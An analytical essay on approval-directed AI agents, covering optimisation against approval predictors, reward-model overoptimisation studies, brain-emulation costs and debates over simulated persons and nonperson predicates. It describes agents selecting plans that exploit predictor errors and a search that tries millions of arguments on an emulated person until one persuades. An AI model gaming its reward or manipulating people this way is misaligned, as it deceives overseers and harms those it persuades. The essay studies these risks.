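In 2023 Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that this worked because the scenarios were common in the training text. They changed a few words in 30 of the scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. For example, a man who cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became one who does it "to shave him". They had 374 people and four language models rate either the original or the changed version from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The instructions warned that some items might seem bizarre but were not mistakes.

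The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but on the reworded ones the correlations were 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 for Centaur and 0.64 for Llama. The average person's rating moved by 2.2 points when the words changed, while GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.4. People disapproved of cutting an elder's beard to shame him (−2.9) and mildly approved of shaving him (+0.5), but GPT-4o-mini gave both about −3.9. People liked a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners (+2.6) and disliked one to free rightfully convicted ones (−1.4), but GPT-4o-mini rated both 3.8 or higher.

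Language models seem to predict well when a story is reworded but keeps its structure, and badly when similar wording takes on a different meaning. Centaur predicted people's choices in the magic carpet story, even though it shared few words with the spaceship story. This suggests that Schröder and colleagues go too far when they conclude that language models generalise to text that looks similar and not to situations with similar meanings.

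The tested models are also old or small now, and a current frontier model would probably notice the difference between shaming and shaving. Models can gain this kind of skill quickly. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had models forecast the results of one large study of emotions and gender. GPT-3.5's forecasts correlated at 0.07 with the results and GPT-4's at 0.89, slightly above the 0.87 of 119 experts. The rewording experiment still shows that a correlation of 0.99 on familiar cases guarantees very little about cases that only resemble them.

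Schröder and colleagues also cite a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that no practical procedure can find a model that responds like a human to every possible input just by observing human behaviour. So any learned predictor must fail somewhere, though the proof doesn't show where. The proof would apply equally to a person-like model fitted to human behaviour.

A predictor could easily misjudge the memory treatment in this way. Almost every word of the treatment's description also appears in descriptions of ordinary dementia drugs, which people welcome, but their verdict may depend on the short clause about caring less.

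### The best of a million plans

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the cases and the model rated them. An approval-directed agent instead searches through many plans and carries out the one its predictor scores highest, which favours plans that the predictor overrates.

Suppose a predictor gives each plan a score S = V + E, where V is how strongly Hugh would really approve of the plan and E is the predictor's error. Suppose also that V and E are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of a million draws from that curve is about 4.86 on average. S has a standard deviation of √2, so the best score among a million plans is about 4.86 × √2, or 6.9, on average. V and E contribute equally to the spread of S, so on average each accounts for half of any score. The top-scoring plan therefore has a V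 of about 3.4 on average, and the other 3.4 is error.

If the correlation between scores and real approval is r, the winner's real approval is r × 4.86 on average, and a fraction r² of its score reflects real approval.

| Correlation r | Winning score | Winner's real approval | Real share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 98% |
| 0.85 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 72% |
| 0.71 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 50% |
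| 0.53 | 9.2 | 2.6 | 28% |

The top row uses GPT-4o-mini's correlation on the original scenarios, and the bottom row uses its correlation on the reworded ones. We can't learn from thirty scenarios how a predictor behaves on the best of a million plans, but the rows show how much would be lost if the correlation fell by that much.

This is not yet a serious problem, because a plan worth 3.4 is far better than the average plan, which is worth 0. Searching harder also still helps. If the agent searches a trillion plans instead, the highest score rises to about 10 and that plan's real approval to about 5.

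Designers can also correct the inflated score if they know how much of it is error. If half of every score is error, they can halve all the scores, and the winner gets 3.4, which is what it's worth. Christiano's rule requires something like this, since Arthur is supposed to use Hugh's expected rating. But to know how much to take off, somebody has to have checked the predictor on plans like the winner, and nobody has done that for a novel plan.

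Suppose that 999,000 of the million plans are of familiar kinds, and that the predictor's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 1,000 are strange, and its errors on them have a standard deviation of 3. Real approval varies equally in both groups. The best-scoring familiar plan has a predicted approval of about 5.4 and a real approval of about 4.3. The best-scoring strange plan has a predicted approval of about 10 and a real approval of about 1. The agent picks the strange plan, even though people would approve of the familiar one much more.

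This is a better argument for step 2 than the one about superhuman imagination, because even an AI that mostly thinks of ordinary plans will tend to choose an unusual one if its predictor makes its biggest mistakes on unusual plans. It also shows why average accuracy is a poor guide, since this predictor looks excellent over the whole million plans.

### When the errors have heavy tails

The calculation changes more drastically if very large errors are more common. Under a normal distribution, an error of 10 practically never happens. Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than x falls off as 1/x³. The largest error among a million plans is then around 100. The winner is almost certainly the plan with that error, and its real approval is about 0.04 on average, so the agent does little better than picking a plan at random. With a trillion plans, the largest error is around 10,000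 and the winner's real approval is even closer to zero, so searching harder makes the result worse.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a version of this for the way companies commonly train language models. That method rewards answers that a learned predictor rates highly and penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. If the predictor's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, loosening the penalty lets the true value rise without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the model can reach an arbitrarily high score despite the penalty while its answers are no better than before. The researchers searched for extreme scores in existing predictors and found results consistent with light tails, but warned that later predictors might differ.

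Hugh's ratings run from 0 to 1, so no error in predicting them can be as large as 100. But the plan with the highest predicted rating can still be one the predictor overrated. If one plan in the million deserves a 1 and the predictor wrongly gives a 1 to a thousand others, an agent that picks at random among the top scorers will find the good plan about once in a thousand tries.

The agent may also be able to search through descriptions. If it tries a million wordings of the memory treatment on its predictor, and Hugh's considered verdict wouldn't depend on the wording, then all of the improvement in the score is error.

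An emulation would still have part of this problem. People's verdicts vary from day to day, so an agent that ran an emulated Hugh once on each plan would tend to choose plans he happened to judge generously. Running him again on the top-rated plans would help, but it would require more emulation. A faithful emulation would, however, avoid the extra error on strange plans, which caused nearly all the damage in the example above.

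### What happened when researchers optimised against a predictor

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect directly. A reward model is a learned predictor of which answers people would prefer, and developers use it to train chatbots, so it's an approval predictor for short pieces of text. Collecting enough human verdicts would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to predict which answers the gold model would score higher. Then they selected answers from a language model, or trained it to produce answers, that scored well on a small model, and checked how the gold model scored those answers.

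The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. For the simplest method, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gold score followed the formula d(α − βd). The variable d is the square root of the KL divergence and measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the language model's usual ones, while α and β are constants for each small model. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself on the scores, the formula was d(α − β log d). Bigger reward models and more training data made the decline less severe.

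Real approval peaked in this experiment, so the errors were not independent and normal. With such errors, it would have kept rising roughly in proportion to d, and β would have been zero. If Kwa and colleagues are right that current reward models have light tails, the decline more likely came from errors that grew as the answers became more unusual, as in the example with the 1,000 strange plans. This is a guess, because the two teams studied different models.

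*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Quality often got worse before training had completed one pass through the data.

These experiments support step 3 more strongly than any of the survey studies, but the gold model they use as a stand-in for people has blind spots too. They also tested ordinary chatbot answers rather than decisions about something like a new medical treatment, though the optimisation went wrong even on those ordinary answers.

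### Outcomes with no precedent

No study described here has tested a forecast of people's approval of an unprecedented outcome. Some of Schröder and colleagues' scenarios come close by accident. In one, a man who blocks his wife "from leaving home or interacting with others" was changed to block her "from leaving earth or interacting with aliens". People had rated the original −3. They rated the new version about 0 on average but disagreed widely, while GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.7. This is a single silly item and an old model, and the people who rated it can't have thought about it for long.

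One practical reason for the gap is that researchers need real verdicts to score forecasts. They can get quick ratings of a description by asking people, but they can't learn how people judge an outcome after living with it until someone has done so, and by then it has a precedent. Even so, researchers are starting to use simulated people to evaluate new policies. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) had simulated adults with different skills evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. Bickley cautions that a simulated sample may be least reliable on emerging issues and fast-moving events, where the patterns in the training data are out of date.

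So nobody knows whether learned predictors fail on the cases that step 3 is about. Existing results suggest that a good predictor today would probably be right that a sample of Americans would like the memory treatment less than an ordinary dementia drug, though it might exaggerate the difference. It would be much less reliable at predicting whether a particular 70-year-old man would refuse the treatment. The same forecast would also deserve much less trust if an AI had found the treatment by searching a million possible interventions for the one with the highest predicted approval than if a chemist had come across it by chance.

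## Would only a person-like model succeed where learned predictors fail?

The experiments so far leave open whether learned predictors fail on novel plans. Step 4 is the claim that, if they do, a person-like model would get the answer right and nothing else would. A person-like model reaches its forecast through internal steps resembling the person's own thinking and feeling. The first half of the claim could be true without the second, since an emulated Hugh might forecast the real Hugh very well, and a much less lifelike model that needs far less computation might do so too.

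### What a model can copy from a person

The least lifelike model is a regression, a formula that multiplies facts about a case by fitted weights and adds them up. One commenter on *Recent AI safety work*, Christiano's announcement of his ideas about approval, pointed out that ordinary methods like this could already estimate the probability that someone approves of an action, much as online shops forecast purchases. For the memory treatment, the formula might weight the man's age and whether he nursed a parent with dementia. It captures only a statistical connection between people's circumstances and their verdicts, and doesn't model how he reaches his.

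A language model copies patterns in how people talk about illness, memory and family, along with anything this man has told an interviewer. It can give only a verdict, or it can play the part of the man and write out his reasoning first. The written reasoning resembles a person's thinking, but the computation that produces each word may be nothing like it.

A coarse cognitive model copies a few mental mechanisms that psychologists have identified. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) built one of a person who watches someone else act and predicts their next move. It is an instance-based learning model, which stores past experiences and predicts from those that resemble the present situation. They compared its predictions with those of people who did the same task, then extended it to cases where the person being watched believes something false. The model includes memories and a way of recalling them,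 but leaves out other parts of a mind, such as boredom or opinions about the experimenter. A similar model of the man at seventy might include his memories of his mother's illness, his dislike of losing things and a rule for how his mood affects what he remembers.

An emulation copies a person's brain cells, and its builders have to choose how much detail to include. They might copy only which neurons connect and when they fire, or also the chemistry inside each neuron. They don't have to know why the man they are copying loves his wife, because the copy includes whatever makes him love her. This makes emulation look attractive for predicting whether he would approve of novel plans, since nobody knows in advance which of his characteristics will matter.

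A bigger model doesn't necessarily resemble a person more closely. A language model may have 70 billion parameters and a cognitive model only a dozen, but we know the cognitive model's steps resemble a person's because someone designed them to.

### Planets and pocket watches

Yudkowsky's original case for step 4 is an analogy with the planets. Early astronomers predicted planetary movements with epicycles, circles moving on other circles, which had little to do with the real solar system. After Newton, astronomers could calculate where a simplified Uranus would be from moment to moment. Their predictions were so accurate that they deduced that Neptune existed from the remaining error in Uranus's orbit. Yudkowsky calls this prediction through "pointwise similarity" and expects the most precise model of a human to work the same way.

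The example suits step 4 because Neptune was new. With enough epicycles, an astronomer could have fitted the odd motion of Uranus afterwards without suspecting another planet. A model with the right forces led astronomers to a planet outside the record, and an approval predictor must also go beyond its record to handle a novel plan.

But the model contained very little of Uranus. It described the planet with seven numbers, for its mass, position and velocity, and astronomers could ignore the weather because the orbit doesn't depend on it. They didn't have to step the planet through its orbit either. Urbain Le Verrier, who worked out in 1846 where to look for Neptune, belonged to a tradition that mostly wrote the pull of the other planets as long sums of sines and cosines, rather like epicycles. Understanding the mechanism gave astronomers these sums, which let them calculate the planet's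 position on a given date without calculating the days before it.

The analogy therefore supports using a model with the right variables, which may be far fewer than the thing being modeled has. Nobody knows the equivalent of the seven numbers for predicting a man's verdict on the memory treatment, and there may be thousands of them. But the history of astronomy gives no particular reason to think they must include everything that makes him a person.

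Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues, in *Virtually Impossible*, use a pocket watch to make a similar point. Someone who watched its hands for a few hours could write a short program that draws a seemingly perfect copy on a screen. The copy would stop matching the watch as soon as conditions changed. The real watch stops after several days if nobody winds it, and a strong magnet or a soaking may ruin it, but the program would keep running.

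This is a small example of step 3, and knowing the mechanism would solve the problem. How much of the mechanism a model has to copy depends on the new condition it will face. To forecast that the watch will stop, you need to know that it has a spring and roughly how long the spring lasts, but you don't need to know about the gears. The memory treatment changes the connection between remembering something and caring about it, so a model that got this connection right might forecast the man's verdict even if it contained nothing about his eyesight or how he learned to swim.

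Kugele and colleagues asked whether scientists could experiment on simulated humans instead of real ones. They think the simulation would have to match people in how their minds choose actions, in their bodies and surroundings, in their personal and evolutionary history, and in their culture and institutions. A judge's ruling, for example, depends on laws, precedents and other people in the courtroom as well as on the judge's brain. They consider matching people in all these ways out of reach for the foreseeable future.

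This is a problem for emulating a man who thinks about the treatment for an afternoon. The real man would phone his daughter. If the emulated man can't, he may reach a different verdict. If he can, the system has to produce her side of the call. An emulated daughter may be another person whom the system might be wronging, and she may want to talk to her brother before she answers, so he might have to be emulated too. The designers could avoid emulating more people by using a learned predictor for the daughter's side of the call, but they would then be relying on it for something that might decide the verdict, which contradicts step 4.

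A model that closely resembles its target can also be inaccurate. Kugele and colleagues cite a figure from cancer research, where less than 8% of promising treatments developed in animals led to successful ones in people. One drug caused catastrophic organ failure in people at doses five hundred times lower than those that had been safe in animals. These failures occurred even though a mouse is a far more lifelike model of a human body than any equation. Similarly, a slightly wrong emulation could match the man on everything familiar and then misjudge the memory treatment, and its designers would find it as hard to check as any other predictor.

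### The limit of unlimited computing

Yudkowsky argues more abstractly on Arbital that, with infinite computing power, the best models of humans would almost certainly involve simulating many possible versions of them. His example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every program that could have produced the observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight and predicts with the weighted mixture. To predict Hugh, it would run programs that work the way Hugh does, along with many others. Practical methods do something similar on a small scale. For instance, a particle filter tracks a moving object by simulating many guesses about its position and dropping those that new observations contradict.

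Yudkowsky grants that an efficient model might instead work with probabilities and never simulate a particular Hugh. You can calculate that two dice have a one in six chance of adding up to seven without rolling them. Similarly, a predictor could keep a 60% probability that Hugh's mother's illness matters most to him through every step of its forecast, without ever simulating a man to whom it definitely matters most.

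This is a real alternative to running an individual, but it takes a lot of computation when many uncertain things interact. Thirty yes-or-no facts about the man have about a billion combinations. The standard approach is to sample some of the combinations and work each one out, which means running particular possible men after all. They would probably be very rough sketches, and whether such sketches could still matter morally is a question for step 5.

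A commenter on *Recent AI safety work* raised the same question about Christiano's idea early on. The commenter assumed that an approval-directed agent contains a near-perfect simulation of a person, and asked how Arthur, the agent, would differ from an uploaded Hugh, the person whose approval it predicts. The reply was that such an agent simulates a person no more than a goal-directed agent simulates the universe. A goal-directed agent predicts which actions lead to the outcome it wants as well as its computing power allows. An approval-directed agent predicts Hugh's approval in the same way, and can satisfy its objective "to varying degrees of excellence".

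The answer included a concession that the agent is more like an emulation in the limit. Hugh can use the agent's help when deciding what to approve, so with infinite computing power the result would be an emulated Hugh with unlimited time, who could start copies of himself and see their conclusions at once. The two sides agree about this limit but disagree about how close a real system would come to it. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows where the threshold lies.

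### What an hour of thought costs

The most extreme person-like model would be an emulation of a whole human brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that running one in real time would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second if it modelled neurons as simple units that fire, 10²² if it modelled the electrical behaviour of each cell in detail, and 10²⁵ if it added the cells' chemistry. The rough consensus at the workshop behind the roadmap was that the necessary level of detail lay somewhere in this range.

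For comparison, a language model with 70 billion parameters would produce about 9,000 words if it wrote out an hour of the man's thoughts at the speed of speech. That is about 12,000 tokens (word fragments), and each token takes roughly two operations per parameter.

| Model | Operations for an hour of thought |
|---|---|
| Regression on 100 facts | 200 |
| Language model writing out the thoughts | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
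| Emulation, simple firing neurons | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Emulation, detailed electrical behaviour | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Emulation, cell chemistry included | 4 × 10²⁸ |

An Nvidia H100 chip performs around 10¹⁵ operations per second under ideal conditions. It could write the man's thoughts in about two seconds. The least demanding emulation would need a thousand of these chips for the full hour, and the middle one would need ten million.

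The table compares costs, not quality. People also don't think only in words, so an hour of silent thought may involve much more than an hour of talk. Even if the same language model thought for a thousand times as long, it would still be about two thousand times cheaper than the cheapest emulation.

Based on these figures, a language model of this size probably can't contain an emulation of the man's neurons, because it does about two million times too little computing. Yudkowsky's fear that training might produce simulated people by accident can therefore apply only to much coarser models of people. The fear could still be justified, because nobody knows how coarse a model of a person can be and still be a person.

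Sandberg and Bostrom's figures also describe the computing needed to copy a brain without understanding it. A superhuman AI that worked out which details of the cells matter could leave out the rest and avoid most of the computation, but its model would then be less like an emulation and more like a cognitive model. Engineers would also have to record how the man's neurons behave and map how they connect. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a reassessment of the 2008 roadmap, treats both as core requirements alongside the simulation.

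### Choosing which thoughts to think

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI for several years, argued that anyone who claims a system can predict what plans a human will make needs to explain why it would succeed. Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, reported his argument in an online discussion. The system might simulate the human physically, but that would take too much computation. Or it might work out what the human is trying to achieve and use its own planning ability to find the plan the human would come up with. In that case the predictor has to be a planner, and people who want to trust it need to understand how its planning works.

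Taylor added her own argument about long deliberation. Much of human thinking consists of choosing what to think about next. Someone solving a hard mathematical problem breaks it into parts, and a predictor of his answer would probably have to do the same. If it chose unhelpful parts, it would waste its effort and get the answer wrong. She thought this was clear when the human thinks for two weeks but less clear when he thinks for a minute, since shallow pattern recognition might then be enough. She wasn't completely convinced by the wider argument and was trying to present it in its best form.

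Her point has held up fairly well. In the same discussion, Christiano mentioned a suggestion that a simple network can directly learn whatever a human can do in a tenth of a second. Language models have since gone far beyond that, largely by writing out intermediate steps, which means they choose what to work on next.

But the argument doesn't reach step 4, because a person-like model's steps must resemble the person's. Taylor noted that the predictor's planning would have to be at least as competent as the human's "without necessarily using similar intermediate steps". This is a reason to expect a capable thinker inside the predictor, but that thinker might be thoroughly alien. She found this frightening because a predictor that was good at planning but mediocre at working out what humans want might do well in training and then occasionally produce plans for the wrong goal.

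Another participant doubted that planning even needs to be built in. Weather forecasters' programs learn weather without any special faculty for it, and this participant thought that an approximate model of a person's thoughts, far less detailed than a model of his full brain, could predict most of what he does. Taylor replied that a very good weather model might also need to make choices, such as simulating clouds only in an important region. The two positions are compatible. Together they suggest that an efficient predictor of the man's afternoon could use shallow patterns for most of it and work through in detail only the few minutes that decide the verdict, perhaps the phone call.

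Taylor's mathematical example differs from the memory treatment in a way that helps step 4. If the man does a sum correctly, any method that gets the sum right will predict his answer. His verdict on the treatment can't be predicted this way, because no answer is correct apart from what he cares about. The predictor needs his values, including how he weighs a perfect memory against an attachment to what is in it. If nothing he has said or done reveals that, even a system that plans brilliantly on his behalf has to guess, whereas an emulation contains that trade-off even though no one has observed it.

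This seems to be the strongest reason to believe step 4. It requires the trade-off to be settled enough in his brain to produce a stable verdict, but not to show up in any other kind of evidence. People whose verdicts change from week to week may not have a settled trade-off. If he does have one, it has probably affected other things he has done, such as whether he visits his parents' graves or took antidepressants when a doctor offered them, and a good enough learned predictor might infer it from those choices. Whether they provide enough evidence is an empirical question, and the answer varies by person and plan.

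One argument for emulation is that the best predictor of people must contain their workings, because predicting something well is closely related to compressing it. But a predictor with limited capacity keeps only the workings that improve its forecasts. Another argument is that you can learn the results of some processes only by running them, but nobody has shown that a person's yes-or-no verdict is the result of such a process.

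### What researchers find inside current predictors

Yudkowsky himself later gave a reason to doubt that learned predictors come to think like people. A language model has to predict everything people write, including the results of experiments and the mistakes of particular authors, which is harder than being any one of those authors. He compared the model to an actress who can play an error-prone character without being error-prone. Because the model's task differs from being human, he wrote, it would be surprising if the model solved it by thinking as humans do.

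One reply was that copying human steps may still help a model. To predict how a news story will turn out, it can guess directly, or it can predict how a person would reason about the story and use that reasoning. Another critic thought the easiest way to predict a person's systematic errors would often be to go through the process that produces them, and that random errors can't be predicted with reasonable effort. On that view, a predictor would be person-like only where imitation was easier than the alternatives.

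Interpretability research, which examines the computations inside trained models, provides some direct evidence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The model gave the answer and explanation a person would give without following the steps a person would use.

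The same study also found some steps that resemble human ones. When Claude wrote rhyming verse, features for possible rhyming words became active before it began the line, and it then wrote towards one of them, as a human poet might. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) could tell from language models' internal activity whether a character in a story held a true or false belief. Altering this activity greatly changed the models' performance on questions about beliefs. So language models seem to track what people think, at least in short stories, and an approval predictor has to do this, among other things.

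Neither study traced how a model forecasts a particular person's considered verdict. Representing that a character believes something is also very different from going through the character's thoughts, just as a biographer can know that her subject was jealous without feeling jealous. The results do count against assuming that a system reasoned as a human would because it gave a human answer, or because it describes human reasoning when asked. They don't show what a much more capable predictor would do on a much stranger question, and researchers can explain only part of what happens inside these models. This limited understanding is an even greater problem for tests of whether a computation is a person.

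### Would an emulated Hugh be a good judge?

An accurate emulation of Hugh avoids the extra errors that learned predictors make on strange plans, which can mislead a search. But it would also reproduce any mistakes Hugh himself would make in judging those plans.

If the man would misread the dosage, his emulation would too. Like Yudkowsky's actress, a learned predictor could represent his mistake without making it, so it could forecast both that he will approve and that his approval will depend on a misreading. The designers of an emulation would have to notice the mistake themselves and run the emulation again with the dosage explained. They could also try to remove his tendency to misread things, but each edit would reflect someone else's opinion about how he ought to think.

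Persuasion is a bigger problem. Real people remember that someone tried to talk them into something yesterday, and they become suspicious or annoyed. An emulated man can be restarted from the same moment each time, so a search can try a million arguments on him and he hears each one fresh. Suppose only one argument in 100,000 would persuade him to accept the memory treatment. A search through a million arguments would then almost certainly find one (the chance of finding none is about 0.005%). This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the search keeps whichever argument scores highest.

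In some experiments, language models have already persuaded people more effectively than human participants did. An AI that could rehearse on a copy of its listener would presumably be even more persuasive.

A misleading argument is harder to catch with an accurate emulation than with a learned predictor. If an argument fools a learned predictor, it may well fail to persuade the real person, so asking them would reveal the error. An argument that persuades a faithful emulation would probably persuade the person too, so asking them would only confirm the forecast. Someone would still have to decide which arguments the emulation may hear and how many times the system may try to persuade it.

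## Can a system tell whether people would object to the way it predicts them?

Even if some plans do need a person-like model, the AI could avoid wronging anyone if it could recognise which of its models were people and never run them. An approval-directed agent might treat this question like any other and predict whether Hugh would approve of the computation it was about to run. But it would have even less evidence to go on than with the memory treatment, because families have long argued over medicines, while hardly anyone has had to decide whether a program that predicts an old man's opinion deserves protection.

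### Is a simulated man a person?

Whether a model of a person is conscious depends largely on what consciousness is, and researchers disagree about that. Computational functionalists hold that a system is conscious if it carries out the right computations, whatever it is made of. If they are right, a faithful enough emulation of the man at seventy would be conscious, because it computes what his brain computes. Whether a cruder model would be conscious depends on which computations matter. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew on neuroscientific theories of consciousness to identify features to look for in an AI, in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). One such theory ties consciousness to a "global workspace", a small shared store whose contents are available to many specialised processes at once. Finding such features in a system should make us more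 confident that it is conscious, but would not prove it.

A regression on a hundred facts has no such workspace. A coarse cognitive model of the man might have one, because psychologists could build one in, and the model would need a tiny fraction of an emulation's computing. So if functionalism is true, a model's small size doesn't make it safe to run.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, doubts that computation is enough for consciousness, which he argues depends on our nature as living organisms. If he is right, step 5 would be false, because a perfect emulation on ordinary chips could predict the man's every word and feel nothing, just as a simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet. Seth thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things.

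Someone could find Seth's view very likely and still have reason to worry. Suppose a designer gives it a 90% chance of being true, thinks that emulations are people if it is false, and lets an AI run a trillion of them. The expected number of victims is 100 billion. The number would be smaller if a model can be a person to some degree, as a few readers of the 2008 post suggested, but a trillion rough models of Hugh that each count as a thousandth of a person would still add up to a billion people.

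An inaccurate model isn't safe either, since one that gets Hugh badly wrong might just be someone else.

### Could an AI predict what people would call mind crime?

People who can't settle these questions themselves might ask an advanced AI to predict what they would say about personhood after thinking for a thousand years. Yudkowsky objects that this request is unusually likely to make the AI run conscious models of people thinking about personhood, so we would need the answer before we could safely ask for it. He calls this the development-order issue.

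Christiano challenged Yudkowsky in the comments on Arbital. He asked him to consider the first AI that could predict his answers to questions like "Might X constitute mindcrime?", where X describes a computation in ordinary language. The AI could make some mistakes, but it would have to answer "maybe" for every real mindcrime and "definitely not" for most useful computations. If running this AI does no serious moral harm, it can be used to check everything else, and the ordering problem goes away. If running it does serious harm, a program for answering questions must contain suffering people, which Christiano found implausible on its face. He asked why such questions should be so much harder than others that look similar, and what sort of computation would be both hard to classify and hard to avoid.

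This is a good challenge because it requires so little of the system, which can answer "maybe" about a brain emulation without having a theory of consciousness. Language models now also support the challenge, since they can discuss people's moral views in some detail with far less computing than a brain emulation would need.

The weak point of Christiano's system is that it needs a description of what it judges. "A simulated man hears about a drug and becomes upset" is easy to flag, but a trained network doesn't come with such a description. We can say for certain only that it multiplies billions of numbers together, which is also true of networks that recognise cats. Before the system could judge a network, somebody or something would have to work out what the network was doing, and interpretability researchers can do that only in part.

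Yudkowsky accepted the conclusion that Christiano found implausible. He thought that answering such questions well enough took nearly the same abilities as a complete solution to building a friendly AI, and that a learned predictor of his answers might answer them that well by simulating trillions of versions of him. He has a case for the first claim, since a question about consciousness in an unfamiliar program is very far from ordinary human judgements. But he gave no separate argument that a predictor would need simulated people to answer it. That claim is step 4 again, so anyone who doubts it for the memory treatment can doubt it here.

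Christiano also proposed a fix, meant as a response to the article itself. He argued that a sophisticated AI can have preferences about its own thinking. If its goal were whatever an idealised Yudkowsky would judge good after a thousand years of thought, it would soon realise that this Yudkowsky would be unhappy about a literal simulation of himself, so it wouldn't run one. A primitive understanding of his views would be enough to rule out the worst offences, or at least to show the AI that it should ask a human first. Christiano added that an AI able to overpower humanity but unable to reason like this would be catastrophic for other reasons.

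The patch seems right for emulations. Even without knowing Hugh's views on consciousness, we can guess that he would object to an AI copying him a trillion times and deleting the copies. The patch helps less with an intermediate case, such as a compact model of his memories and moods that might or might not feel something.

Yudkowsky's next reply was about these cases. Suppose the AI starts with a working definition of a person that covers most, but not all, of what we would count as people if we had unlimited time to think. If the AI then looks for the best model of Hugh among the programs that its definition doesn't count as people, the model it finds is unusually likely to be one of the people the definition missed. It might even be an ordinary simulated person in disguise. A better definition could fix this, but to get one we would have to ask the AI to simulate us or to predict the results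 of simulating us.

Christiano replied that the AI knows why it is running a program and what the program contains. If it is running the program to predict what a person will do, "that's a tipoff". He also said that the AI would choose its thoughts as it chooses its actions, by doing what it ought to do as best it can tell, rather than thinking of a method and then submitting it to a conscience for inspection. He quoted Yudkowsky's own phrase, "you just build the conscience, and that is the AI". The AI could ask about marginal cases or avoid them, so long as this took few resources compared with the rest of the project. He added that any insight Yudkowsky would have put into a formal definition could go into a written guide to what Yudkowsky would say.

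The tip-off is useful to an AI that mostly studies chemistry and occasionally has to think about people. It is less useful to an approval predictor, which does everything in order to predict a person. The AI could still ask Hugh once whether it may use a certain kind of model, instead of asking at every forecast. But Hugh would have to judge whether the compact model of his moods feels anything, which he doesn't know.

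Christiano conceded that his approach depends on a match between the abilities that guide the AI's thinking and those it uses to assess that thinking. He said the same was true of the whole project of building such an AI. This is a fair reply to someone who accepts the project, but it doesn't show that the abilities would develop together. An AI might become good at modelling people years before it became good at judging which of its models mattered.

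Yudkowsky agreed that the AI should think whatever thoughts it ought to think. But he ended by asking which abilities to understand humans and detect mind crime it would acquire, and in what order, without committing a lot of mind crime on the way. He thought an AI that didn't simulate people could have a large record of his remarks on the subject and still be confused about what he meant or how to apply it to computer programs. Christiano didn't describe a sequence of abilities in that discussion. Another commenter raised the opposite danger, that a scrupulous AI might keep refining its idea of a person forever without doing anything useful.

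I think Christiano is right about the easy cases, and language models are some evidence that these cases extend further than Yudkowsky expected. Experiments can partly settle how far they extend, but the results may come too late. Yudkowsky (2016) raised that worry in another thread, in reply to the suggestion that the difficulty of such learning problems is an empirical question. One side might see a fault in a simple system and expect more predictive power to fix it, and the two sides might not find out who was right until it mattered. Mind crime has the same problem in reverse, since a small predictor that contains no minds tells us little about whether a large one would.

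### A test for programs that are definitely not people

Yudkowsky's own proposal was the nonperson predicate, a test that returns 1 for every program that would be or contain a person if someone ran it. For any other program it may return 0 or 1, so a 0 means "definitely not a person" and a 1 means "don't know". The AI may run a program that gets a 0. It can also have several predicates and run a program if any of them returns 0. Yudkowsky hoped that quick predicates would clear the vast majority of an AI's models and that only models of people would need more careful ones. The drawback is that if one predicate wrongly returns 0 for a program, the program gets past the whole collection.

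Allowing the test to return "don't know" helps a lot. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But a test that passes programs without loops and returns "don't know" for all others never wrongly reports that a program will stop. A nonperson predicate could likewise return "don't know" for any computation it can't show is not a person.

A test that is only cautious is easy to write, however. Arbital's *Nonperson predicate* gives the example "Rocks are okay, everything else might be a person", which never clears a person but is useless. An approval predictor needs a test that also clears some model that forecasts Hugh's verdicts well.

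One reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post suggested approving any function that provably can't be written as a single repeated step, which would approve one or two matrix multiplications. A language model that answers in one word might pass, but one that writes out its reasoning wouldn't, because it feeds each word back into itself. The idea has some support, since some theories of consciousness require feedback. But an ordinary computer runs every program by repeatedly fetching the next instruction and carrying it out, so the rule needs a definition of repetition that doesn't ban every program. It also needs a reason to think consciousness requires that kind of repetition.

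A test also cannot safely approve certain broad types of program. A type is Turing-complete if its members can carry out any computation that a computer can. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, is Turing-complete, so a large enough grid could run an emulation of Hugh. If that emulation would be a person, no test can safely approve Game of Life programs as a group. Yudkowsky makes the same point on Arbital about gravity, since an enormous system of orbiting bodies could in principle encode a computer that encodes a person.

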